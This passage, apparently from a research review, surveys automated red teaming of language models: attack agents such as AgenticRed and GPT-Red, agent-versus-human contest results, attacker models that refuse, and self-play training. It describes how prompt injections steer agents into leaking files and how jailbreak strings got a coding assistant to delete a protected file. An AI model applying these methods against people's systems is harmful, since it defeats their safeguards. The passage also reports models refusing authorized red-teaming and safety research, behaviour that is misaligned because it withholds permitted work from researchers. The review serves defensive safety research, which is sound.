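A network trained on one target also did better than random choice on another. After training on Llama-3-70B, the exploiting version succeeded in 56% of attempts on Mistral-7B, almost as often as when it had trained on Mistral itself. After training on Mistral, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on Llama, compared with 45% when it had trained on Llama. Some tactics may work on both models, but the same result would appear if both models tended to answer the same requests regardless of tactic.

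In a separate test on HarmBench, a public benchmark, the researchers assigned the network 400 goals and let it choose only the tactic. It succeeded on all the goals against Mistral-7B and on 93% against Llama-3-70B, compared with published figures of 98% and 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* notes that the network had already trained for 10,000 trials and could make up to 150 attempts per goal.

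The budget of 150 attempts matters because the test didn't compare the network with random selection of tactics. In the main experiment, random selection succeeded in about 9% of attempts on Llama-3-70B. If every attempt at every goal had that chance, 150 attempts would almost guarantee a success on each goal. Many HarmBench goals are surely harder than that, but random selection might still have come close to the network's 93%. Testing both methods on the same fixed set of goals would show how much the learning adds.

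### Letting a model design the attacker

AutoRedTeamer and Adaptive Instruction Composition both work within a structure that people designed. In *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026), a model, GPT-5, also designs the structure. It reads the code and results of earlier attack systems and writes several new ones. The program tests these on a small set of goals, gives the best one a full evaluation and adds it to the archive for the next generation.

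*Agent Against Agent* (2026) explains that comparing many designs in such a search requires a very large number of calls, because testing an attacker on a single example usually takes several rounds with the target. Its researchers designed their prompt injection agent by hand and used ablations to check each choice. AgenticRed reduces the number of calls by fully evaluating only one design per generation.

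The search began with two systems, the better of which succeeded on 50% of HarmBench goals against Llama-2-7B. Within six generations, GPT-5 had written a system that succeeded on 96%. The best human-designed system in the comparison succeeded on 60%. Yuan and colleagues report success rates of 98% on Llama-3-8B and 100% on Qwen3-8B.

The search used the HarmBench judge to pick its winners, so it could have favored designs that exploit the judge's mistakes. To check for this, Yuan and colleagues had five people label 200 of the answers. The people agreed with 91% of the judge's "harmful" verdicts, so most of the successes appear to be real. However, the judge labeled a quarter of the harmless answers harmful.

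The researchers changed one part of the setup at a time. The designs still beat the baselines with a weaker attacker model inside the system, so the strength of the attacker model can't explain the whole gain. But the search produced much less effective systems when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer, and progress stopped after the second generation when the researchers removed the better of the two starting systems. The search therefore depended on both a capable designer and good earlier work, as did the agents that rewrote attacks in RedDarwin and *Claudini*.

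AgenticRed doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's structure, because GPT-5 changed the attacks along with the workflow. The winning system used several known jailbreak methods that GPT-5 had learned about in training. It also mixed and mutated prompts, a technique that appeared in all ten generations of one search. Yuan and colleagues see this repetition as a weakness, because a designer that keeps reusing published ideas is unlikely to find new ones.

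The designs also worked on commercial models that were not used in the search, succeeding 100% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 48% on Claude Haiku 4.5. X-Teaming, an earlier system of several cooperating agents, had reached 95.5% and 47.5%. Yuan and colleagues took the X-Teaming figures from another paper, so differences in query budgets or setup could explain such small gaps.

### The harness and the model

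A company can improve its attack agent by improving the harness or buying a stronger model. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Lasso found the harness can influence red-teaming performance as much as the underlying model. Lasso has a commercial interest in the subject, so the finding needs independent confirmation. The size of each effect also depends on which harnesses and models a study compares. For example, a study that compares a poor harness with a good one, but uses two similar models, will make the harness look more important than the model.

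The best test would run several models in each of several harnesses, with the same targets and budgets. It would also show whether some models benefit more from a harness than others. GPT-Red is a reason to expect that some do. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI trained it to attack with a tool for querying the target. When Wallace and colleagues gave both models that tool, GPT-Red used it more often and had a higher success rate for the same number of calls.

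They also compared GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red in a harness that let the attacker move between ten tasks and carry lessons from one to another. The attacker tried to make a version of OpenAI's coding agent leak data. Over three runs each, the models did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Because the harness was the same and GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, the comparison isolates the effect of the extra training fairly well, though ten tasks are too few to estimate its size precisely.

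A larger model isn't always a better attacker. Rahman and colleagues ran ATTCK-R with three Qwen3 models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, succeeded on 65% of goals, and the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 76%. If all three count equally toward the 70.6% average, the 32-billion-parameter model succeeded on about 71%. In RedDarwin, the same library also helped one agent more than another, but with only 20 goals, the difference could be due to chance.

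In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Panfilov and colleagues ran the same kinds of attack with more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were generally better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. This is broader evidence than a comparison of two or three models, but the models also differed in their developers and training, so the trend doesn't prove that capability alone caused the difference. The trend relates success to the capability gap between attacker and target, so an agent's success rate can fall when a stronger target comes out, even if the agent hasn't changed.

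Strong models can also jailbreak other models with very little harness. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each model received written instructions, then planned and carried out conversations with nine target models without further help. They reported a success rate of 97% across all combinations of models. This shows what such models can do without an attack library, but not how much their reasoning contributed. Measuring that would require the same model to attack the same targets with its reasoning turned on and off.

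## Automated agents compared with human testers

The evidence is mixed on whether agents end up with fewer refusals than people who test a model by hand, even though people get tired or run out of ideas and an agent can continue for as long as someone pays for it. Some studies find that automation does better, and others find that people break defenses that automated attacks could not. The results differ partly because the studies count different things and allow very different numbers of attempts.

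### Refused attempts and refused goals

A tester can count refusals, like successes, by attempt or by goal. A count by goal includes only the goals the target still refuses when the tester stops. Suppose an agent sends 20 messages for each of ten goals and succeeds on every goal with the last message. A person sends two messages for each goal and succeeds on five goals with the second. The agent failed in 95% of its attempts and the person in 75%, but the agent achieved every goal and the person only half.

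Two public contests run by the security company Gray Swan show how far apart the two counts can be. In the first, in spring 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave in 44 specified ways (Gray Swan, 2025). The second, later that year, tested prompt injections. To succeed, an attack had to make an AI agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people took part.

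| Target | Contest | Attempts | ASR by attempt | Goals that someone achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning on) | first | 110,089 | 1.5% | 44 of 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | second | about 12,000 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | second | about 19,600 | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest success rate by attempt of any model in the first contest, yet people achieved every goal against it.

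Some attempts in these contests failed for reasons other than refusal. A target may overlook an injection, misunderstand it, or follow it but tell the user. To compare refusals, researchers would have to record them separately from other failures, and also record any attacks that the attacker model refused to write.

### The arithmetic of persistence

If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the attacker has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a 96% chance in 30 (1 − 0.9³⁰). An agent that makes 30 attempts per goal will therefore have a success rate 31 percentage points higher than an equally skilled person who makes 10.

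Real goals are not equally hard, however. Suppose that 40% of the goals can never succeed and that the average chance per attempt, across all goals, is still 10%. Each attempt at one of the other goals must then have a 0.10 / 0.60 = 16.7% chance. The expected share of goals achieved after N attempts at each is

0.6 × [1 − (1 − 0.167)^N],

which is about 50% for 10 attempts and 60% for 30. The agent's lead over the person shrinks from 31 points to ten, and making more than 30 attempts gains almost nothing. The average success rate by attempt is the same in both cases, so it can't show how much persistence will help.

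The results for Claude Opus 4.5 look more like the second case. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts at 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 of the scenarios, but they broke only 13. Contestants did not spread their attempts evenly, which explains part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

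### People who wrote programs and people who didn't

The best-known evidence for automation comes from Crucible, a free site where Dreadnode posts puzzles such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 puzzles. Participants who used some automation on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. These rates measure whether a person eventually solved a puzzle, and only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

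"Automated" here means that a participant used a program to send messages. Some programs worked through long lists of variations, and others revised their attacks in response to the replies. The study therefore compares people who wrote programs with people who didn't, rather than agents with people.

Participants also chose their own method, and someone able to write an attack program and willing to spend the time on it is probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor to the site. The way the researchers sorted sessions further lowers the manual group's success rate, because it counts many people who gave up on a puzzle after a few tries as manual testers. They first labeled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models to help sort the less obvious ones.

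Mulla and colleagues warn that people tend to automate the harder puzzles, which could distort the comparison. However, their results for each puzzle show that the choice of puzzles explains very little of the gap. If the manual testers had faced the same mix of puzzles as the people who used automation, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly what they did solve. Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, although for some of these only one or two people solved the puzzle with a program.

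The number of attempts is a more likely explanation. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight. If every attempt had the average 1.97% chance of success, eight attempts would solve a puzzle 15% of the time and 472 would almost always solve it. The actual difference was much smaller because the success rate per attempt ranged from 28% on the easiest puzzle to 0.03% on the hardest, and because people could return for another session. Even so, automated sessions had 59 times as many attempts, but people who used automation solved only 1.5 times as large a share of their puzzles. These results give no reason to think an automated attempt was better than a manual one.

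Dreadnode sells automated testing, and two of the paper's authors, Will Pearce and Nick Landers, also wrote the paper about Dreadnode's attack agent. The figures are useful, but the company has an interest in the conclusion.

### People against defended models

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported that human testers had a large advantage over automated attacks. Scale AI gave experienced testers 240 harmful goals from HarmBench to pursue against four defended versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The researchers ran six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR, on three of these versions and quoted the developers' results for the fourth, Cygnet.

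| Defense | ASR by goal, people | ASR by goal, best automated attack | ASR by goal, any automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper's summary, people had success rates above 70% against defenses with reported single-digit rates for automated attacks. This is true of LAT if each automated attack is counted separately, and of Cygnet according to its developers' figures. It is not true of RR, where people succeeded on only about half of the goals, or of DeRTa, where the automated attacks did fairly well.

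The two sides also worked under different rules. Up to three human testers worked on each goal, for at most 30 minutes each, while the automated attacks ran with default settings. The testers could hold a conversation with the target, but each automated attack had to fit into one message. Li and colleagues left out the multi-turn strategy Crescendo because its code was not yet public. The results may therefore show the advantage of conversation rather than of people, and Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the two sets of figures. The result is now mainly of historical interest because automated attacks that hold conversations have become common.

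*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) came closer to an even test, comparing people with an automated search on 29 prompt injection scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defense. The search used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts, drawn from a mix of high-scoring and randomly picked ones, and could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The people came from a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

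In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares one run of the search with everyone who tried a scenario, possibly several hundred people, and more people means more attempts. If each person had an independent 30% chance of breaking a scenario, ten people would break it 97% of the time. Three runs of the search would also reach 97% if each had an independent 69% chance on every scenario. In practice some scenarios would resist all three runs, but Nasr and colleagues expect repeating the search to help a good deal because its results varied widely between runs.

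The results are closer when the search is compared with individuals. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it did. Three people are too few to show how a typical expert would do, and they did not put the same effort into each scenario.

The contest also shows why the success rate per attempt is a poor measure of human skill. For each defense, the organizers ran two challenges on the same task, one with the defense and one without. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, a larger share of human submissions succeeded with the defense on. For example, 9% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and 24% succeeded when a filter screened for attacks. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so the two challenges probably drew different people, or people applied what they had learned in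 one to the other. The contest also rewarded short attacks, so some entrants who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions that failed.

### GPT-Red and the figure of 13%

OpenAI reported in its announcement of GPT-Red that the agent succeeded on 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated both figures. The scenarios came from the second Gray Swan contest, which OpenAI reproduced on its own systems. The discussion in Wallace and colleagues' paper describes the results as average attack success rates and doesn't repeat the two percentages.

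People very probably broke more than 13% of the scenarios, though the announcement could easily be read to mean that they broke only 13%. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from successful human attacks in the contest, taking at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. It includes 109 attacks on GPT-5.1, which must come from at least 13 scenarios, since 12 could supply only 108. The main contest had 37 scenarios, and GPT-5.1 joined partway through, so people broke at least 35% of the scenarios in which they could attack it.

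The 13% is more likely an average over individual human attacks. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to submit a single attack without testing it, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the human figure represented the combined work of a whole contest. In the original contest, 8,648 of the 67,634 attacks that people submitted for judging succeeded, which is also 13%. However, that figure covers all 13 target models, so the match with the GPT-5.1 figure may be accidental.

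If the 13% is a rate per attempt, persistence could explain much of the gap. GPT-Red could test an attack on the target and revise it before submitting. With an independent 13% chance each time, 13 attempts would produce at least one success 84% of the time. GPT-Red also outperformed GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of calls to the target, so it was not merely persistent. But that comparison is between two models, and the size of GPT-Red's advantage over a person with the same number of tries is unknown.

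Wallace and colleagues note that the result does not show that GPT-Red is better than people in general. It was trained less on jailbreaks, image-based attacks and long conversations than on prompt injection, and a prompt-injection contest is weak evidence of how it would do in those areas.

### Why an agent might do better

The best-supported explanation is that agents make more attempts. It fits the Crucible results and could account for much of the difference in the GPT-Red comparison. But extra attempts help less when they all follow the same line of attack. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and they suggest using the remaining queries for parallel runs.

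An agent can also use a refusal to decide what to try next. Microsoft Research's *RedCodeAgent* describes an agent that attacks AI coding assistants using a set of jailbreak tools and a memory of past successes. After each attempt, the evaluation distinguishes requests the assistant rejected from those it accepted but failed to carry out. In one example, the agent tried to get an assistant to delete a protected file. The assistant rejected the plain request, and then a version with a string of tokens produced by GCG. The agent next combined such a string with a different way of writing the code, and the assistant deleted the file.

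RedCodeAgent succeeded in 72% of cases, compared with 55% for the plain request. Four jailbreak methods used alone all did worse than the plain request (GCG only slightly), probably because a disguised request can get past a refusal but produce code that doesn't work. The researchers measured success by running the code and checking what it did, so the result doesn't depend only on a judge model's rating.

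The agent also had a lower rejection rate than the other methods, but those were all automated, so this isn't evidence that agents get fewer refusals than people. The agent took about 121 seconds per case, compared with 36 for the plain request, so extra attempts may also explain part of its lead.

The experiment with GPT-Red's harness is better evidence that seeing the target's replies helps an agent, because it held the number of calls constant. People also learn from replies, though, so using them may give an agent an advantage over a fixed script but not over a person. One Crucible participant built on earlier answers and extracted a secret on the 12th attempt by recasting the request as a game. In the second Gray Swan contest, people tried about four attacks for every one they submitted for judging.

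Fatigue is harder to separate from the number of attempts. Crucible participants who failed to solve a puzzle spent a median of 42 minutes on it. One automated session revealed the contents of a hidden database table only on its 614th attempt, and Mulla and colleagues think a person would have given up after a few dozen. That shows the value of continuing, but fatigue could also make each attempt worse. In the second Gray Swan contest, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, which gives no sign that attempts got worse. However, the people who got tired may have left while others arrived. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to follow the same people over many attempts.

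The last explanation is that an agent knows more methods than a person does. Few people could write in dozens of languages and apply hundreds of operators, as an agent can. But this range helps only if the extra methods work. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest attacks into 27 strategies and found that switching languages succeeded in only 1.9% of attempts, compared with 3.2% across the whole contest. The automated search in Nasr and colleagues' study also tried many encodings, languages and formats, and people still broke the scenarios that it could not. None of these studies gave people the same attack library as the agent, so we can't tell from them how much the agent's wider knowledge helps.

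### How even the comparisons were

None of these studies gave human testers and automated attackers the same time, number of attempts and level of skill. Nasr and colleagues came closest, using the same scenarios for both and plotting success against the number of queries. On that measure, the pooled human testers were more efficient than the automated search. However, the study did not equalize time, and the contestants ranged from beginners to experts. Li and colleagues hired experienced testers and limited their time, but did not set a matching limit for the automated attacks. In the Crucible data, participants decided how long to work, how many messages to send and whether to use a program. The GPT-Red comparison used the same scenarios and target model for both sides, but did not match their time or number of attempts.

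How an agent compares with human testers depends heavily on the testers' skill. In the second Gray Swan contest, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. In the first, five people each recorded 924 unique breaks. If a unique break is a new combination of model and behavior, as the contest's prize rules suggest, then 22 models and 44 behaviors allowed at most 968, and each of the five achieved at least 95% of them. An agent that beat the average contestant might still be far behind those five.

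Giving agents and human testers the same number of attempts would not by itself make a comparison fair because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, an automated attack can make far more attempts than a person in less time. A company choosing between an agent and a human team would care more about how many weaknesses each finds for the same money. To measure this, researchers could randomly assign experienced testers to work by hand or with an agent, also run the agent alone, and give all three groups the same goals and budget. They would also need to report how many goals the target still refused at the end.

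### What people still do better

People seem better at finding attacks that an automated search misses. In Nasr and colleagues' test, the contestants broke all nine scenarios that the search failed to break. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy in the search's output, which fits OpenAI's earlier complaint that automated attackers tend to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work.

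A single person can also find an attack that works across many scenarios and models. Dziemian and colleagues identified one template, which presents the conversation as a simulation, in 63 successful attacks, all written by one contestant. These attacks covered 21 of 41 scenarios and nine models.

Some of this advantage may already be disappearing. Nasr and colleagues' search used a 2025 model, and GPT-Red is based on a much stronger one. GPT-Red independently discovered a type of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, which Wallace and colleagues say was new to them at the time. People were also using this idea in the Gray Swan contest in late 2025, where it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies.

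People can also question the test itself. Researchers gave GPT-Red its goals and scenarios, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that the agent would not. Human reviewers are still needed to correct the scoring, too. In both Nasr and colleagues' contest and the first Gray Swan contest, people ruled on appeals from contestants who thought the automatic judge had made a mistake.

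In the Crucible data, the median successful manual solution took about a fifth as long as the median automated one. Mulla and colleagues caution that the manual solutions include more of the easy cases, because nobody writes a program for a puzzle they can solve in five minutes. They also say that automation is best suited to systematic searching, but on one puzzle they cite as an example, people working by hand were nearly seven times faster.

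Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with promising ideas and programs explore the variations. This is plausible, but their results don't directly support it. Participants who used only automation solved 76.9% of their puzzles, while those who mixed automated and manual sessions solved 63.1%. Some of those who mixed methods probably switched because their first method had failed, which would mean they were working on puzzles they found harder.

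## When the attacking model refuses to attack

Most attack agents run on chat models that developers have trained to refuse harmful requests. Instructions to jailbreak another model usually include the harmful goal, so the attacking model may refuse them for the same reason the target would refuse the goal.

Some models refuse most attack tasks, and others refuse almost none. No study appears to have compared how many of the same tasks agents and people decline, so it is not clear that agents decline fewer.

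### How often attacker models refuse

Rahman and colleagues tried several models as the attacker in ATTCK-R, their multi-turn attack agent. Most refused, even when the instructions described the task as red teaming. Only the Qwen3 models wrote attacks consistently across JailbreakBench's 100 goals, so all of the paper's main results come from one model family. Llama-3.3-70B produced a usable attack for only 16 to 21 of the 100 goals, depending on the target, and those attacks were mostly weak.

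In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 was about as reluctant, refusing roughly 85% of requests to write attacks. Xiong and colleagues built CoP, which combines written principles into jailbreaks. Their attacker model refused only 16 of 400 goals (4%), but they still added a stage to handle refusals. These rates come from different goals and instructions, so they can't be used to rank the models.

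Some safety-trained models do help with jailbreaking. Gautam and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 spend 30 cycles improving a program that generates jailbreaks. The four reasoning models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested as attackers also took part. DeepSeek-R1 got the most harmful kind of answer from at least one target on 90% of the 70 goals, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and it sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Smaller Qwen3 models were the only reliable attackers in ATTCK-R, so a model's willingness to attack may depend on its size, instructions and harness as well as its family.

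After some successful jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1 also objected to the target's harmful answer on ethical grounds and withdrew from the conversation. This doesn't change a success rate based on the worst answer in each conversation, but it could hide how much further the target would have gone.

The user's stated purpose can also affect how often a model refuses. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how often models refused to help with experiments on other models, a task related to writing jailbreaks but not the same. In one experiment, Claude refused 15–17% of requests when the user gave no purpose or said the work might inform research, and 51% when the user said it was not for research. Kimi's refusal rate rose from 13–18% to 55%, while GPT almost never refused.

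Giving a task a safety purpose doesn't always reduce refusals, however. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 refused research tasks with a safety-related motivation much more often than tasks with a general motivation. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused far fewer of either kind. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice to help with the researchers' own work. It objected to research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities, and a lot of safety testing does one or the other.

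### How an attacker's refusal can make a target look safe

Rahman and colleagues saw Llama-3.3-70B fail in two ways, one of which was that it sometimes refused outright. ATTCK-R requires each answer to have separate fields for the tactics, the plan, the reasoning and the next message. A plain refusal doesn't have these fields, so the program can't read it and the attack stops.

At other times the model filled in every field correctly but wrote a message that didn't attack the target. The target replied, and the conversation could continue this way for many turns. In the "marigold" example, the attacker would chat about gardening until the turns ran out, without ever trying to get the secret word. The researchers found this failure harder to fix than outright refusals.

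Whether the attacking model refuses outright or holds a conversation with no real attack, the judge sees no harmful answer. If the researchers count every goal without a success as a goal the target resisted, they credit the target for the attacker's refusal. An outright refusal at least leaves an error they can find and report. But a conversation with no real attack looks much like one in which the target resisted eight turns of attacks, so someone has to read the attacker's messages to tell the difference.

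The figures for ATTCK-R show how large the effect of refusal could be. Llama-3.3-70B could succeed only on goals for which it wrote a usable attack, so the share of such goals is the highest success rate it could have reached.

| Target | Highest possible ASR by goal, Llama-3.3-70B as attacker | Average ASR by goal, Qwen3 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 21% | 86% |
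| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 65% |

A tester who used only the Llama attacker would conclude that Llama-3.2-1B resists at least 84% of goals, but the Qwen3 attackers broke it on 84%. The smallest Qwen3 attacker is less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3.3-70B. It still averaged a 65% success rate across the eight open-weight targets, because its willingness to attack more than made up for its size.

If the attacker writes a usable attack for a share c of the goals, and a share s of those attacks succeed, then

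measured ASR = c × s.

A measured success rate of 12% with c = 20% means that attacks succeeded on 60% of the goals the attacker attempted. Reporting c reveals the problem, but dividing by it doesn't fully correct the result. The attacker probably accepts the milder goals, which the target is also more likely to answer, so 60% may be too high for the full set. The attacker may well refuse the most dangerous goals, in which case the test doesn't measure how the target responds to them.

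Owiredu-Ashley recorded attacker refusals separately in a pilot of 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. The attacker refused three times, always when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Owiredu-Ashley describes this as three of Gemini's ten possible turns, but the reported averages imply that Gemini's five conversations lasted 41 rounds in total, so the attacker refused in about 7% of rounds. The attacks achieved one of five goals against Gemini and two against Claude Opus 4.6, a difference too small to interpret.

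In earlier trials with longer conversations, the pilot's attacker also stopped attacking without refusing. After about 15 turns, it began to copy the target's friendly tone, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its insights and had dropped the goal. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this drift to training on single messages rather than long conversations.

### Finding an attacker that will attack

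AI companies can avoid most of these problems by using a helpful-only model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. Wallace and colleagues tested the harness with one from OpenAI, so attacker refusals are unlikely to have affected that comparison. But companies keep such models for internal use, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment with the same attacker.

A company can also train a model specifically to attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Training rewarded GPT-Red for valid, successful attacks, so it gained nothing by refusing. If GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, refused or held back on some tasks, part of GPT-Red's lead over it came from greater willingness to attack rather than greater skill.

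Training on a smaller scale than OpenAI's can also produce an attacker that rarely refuses. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker, a Llama-3.1-70B model given about ten hours of extra training, refused in only three of roughly 115 rounds. The drift shows that a model willing to attack may still do it poorly.

Researchers without a specialized model can look for an open-weight model that complies with requests to attack. This takes little effort, and others can repeat the work with the same model. However, refusals limit which attackers a study can include, which is why, according to Panfilov and colleagues, earlier studies mostly used attackers with little safety training, such as Vicuna. Researchers comparing attackers can then confuse a model's willingness to attack with its ability.

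Panfilov and colleagues removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models before comparing them, while trying to preserve the models' general abilities. This makes it much easier to interpret their finding that more capable models attack better. Rahman and colleagues considered doing the same but lacked the time and resources. They also thought such sensitive work belonged in a controlled setting.

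Public attack tools let the user choose the attacking model. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that Dreadnode's agent depends on the abilities of the model behind it, but they don't list attacker refusal among its limitations. If a user picks a model that tends to refuse, the resulting report could make a vulnerable target look safe.

### When people would rather not

Human testers can refuse too, and some have good reason to. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red teaming differs from reviewing harmful posts because testers have to play a malicious person and help create the material. The paper describes reports of poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (the guilt or shame that can follow from acting against one's moral beliefs).

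Knowing that the other party is a machine may not prevent this. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who gave electric shocks to a virtual learner showed physical signs of stress, even though they knew the learner wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when they could communicate with the learner only through text.

It is hard to say how common such distress is among red teamers. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who review, label or test harmful content and interviewed 22, but only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red teaming. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that testers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about the work, but people who volunteer for red teaming may be those who mind it least.

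Suggestions for protecting human testers include ways to decline tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists content warnings, breaks, the right to opt out, and letting testers choose topics they can tolerate. None of this work reports what share of tasks people turn down, so it can't be used to compare their refusal rate with that of models.

The closest direct comparison between people and language models concerns cheating. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes experiments in which Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked both to carry out other people's instructions in two games. One game involved reporting die rolls for money, and the other declaring income for tax. When the instructions were fully dishonest, 42% of people complied in the die game, compared with 93%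 for GPT-4. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%.

Models complied more than people did in that experiment, but the result may not carry over to red teaming. Developers train models heavily against helping with weapons or malware, and probably much less against misreporting a die roll. People could also be more willing to do red teaming than to cheat, because an authorized tester has a good reason to attack, while the people in these games were asked to cheat for someone's profit. The models in the experiment were also from 2024 or earlier.

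Refusals may also reduce coverage more when they come from a model than when they come from a human tester. If one tester won't work on self-harm, a colleague may, but copies of the same model have had the same training and are likely to refuse many of the same goals. A safety-trained agent may also refuse the work that staff find most upsetting, which is a problem for a company that hopes to give the agent that work.

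### Who should have a willing attacker

Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to jailbreak other models, because otherwise a person with no technical skill can use an ordinary reasoning model to do it. But the same training would hinder authorized testers, whom a model can't reliably distinguish from attackers.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem in ordinary security testing. A user who claims to be a Wikipedia security engineer asks Claude Code to look for weaknesses in a test version of the site's login page, and Claude Code refuses. The refusal is right if the user is lying, but if agents refused every such request, security professionals couldn't use them. The paper proposes that agents always refuse to attack the most critical infrastructure and decide many other cases by context. Context can't prove that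 someone has permission, so for the riskiest work, permission probably has to be checked outside the conversation, before the person gets access.

Rahman and colleagues call for something like this. They point out that red teaming research now depends on whether a compliant model is available, and they want controlled facilities where researchers can test the most advanced systems, which they prefer to spreading attack tools widely. Outside evaluators already get some special access to models as targets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes several levels of access, the highest of which could include a model's internals and more than 20 working days for testing. External evaluators had not yet tried such white-box access on closed models. A company could lend out a helpful-only attacker on similar terms, although OpenAI has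 kept GPT-Red to itself.

One argument for open release is that it lets more people do the testing. Dheekonda and colleagues publish their framework for anyone to install, and they argue that red teaming should not require specialist programming skills. Controlled access would let companies decide who examines their products and might favor researchers at well-known institutions. Owiredu-Ashley, who worked without institutional support, had planned 6,000 conversations and could afford 15. Other researchers can also check results more easily when the attacker is public.

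Researchers often release some materials and withhold others. Rahman and colleagues published ATTCK-R's code and its library of tactics but removed harmful details from the example conversations. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful attack prompts but lists the trained attacker model among the released materials, and withholding the prompts offers limited protection if anyone can run the model that generated them.

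Refusals also do little to stop a determined attacker, who can use an open-weight model and remove its safety training. They most hinder people who follow the rules. This weakens the case for restricting attacking models built on models that are already public, but it doesn't justify releasing the strongest ones. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacking models do much worse against targets more capable than themselves, so a freely available one as capable as the best closed models would be much more useful to criminals than another based on an older open model. For the same reason, outside researchers with only weaker attacking models will tend to underestimate how vulnerable the most advanced models are.

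## Using agent-found attacks to train and protect models

When an agent finds an attack that works, developers can train the target model to resist it. They already did this with attacks from human testers and simpler automated methods. Wallace and colleagues argue that these sets of attacks are too small, so a model learns to resist the patterns in them but stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. An attack agent can keep supplying new examples. OpenAI built GPT-Red largely for this purpose and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) released in July 2026.

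### How GPT-Red learned to attack

GPT-Red was trained by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward based on the result, and training makes high-reward behavior more likely. In self-play, the model's opponents learn at the same time.

Suppose that a defender model has to summarize a user's email. A round of training goes roughly like this:

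1. The program picks the task, the defender and a place where an outsider could insert text, such as the body of one email. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send a private file to a stranger.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tests it on the defender a limited number of times, revises it and submits a final version.
3. The program checks that the attack is valid. GPT-Red may change only the text assigned to it, and sometimes the attack must also fit a set format or length. An invalid attack earns nothing.
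4. The program inserts a valid attack into the email, and the defender continues its task from there.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender sends the file. The defender earns one for ignoring the injected instruction and finishing the summary.
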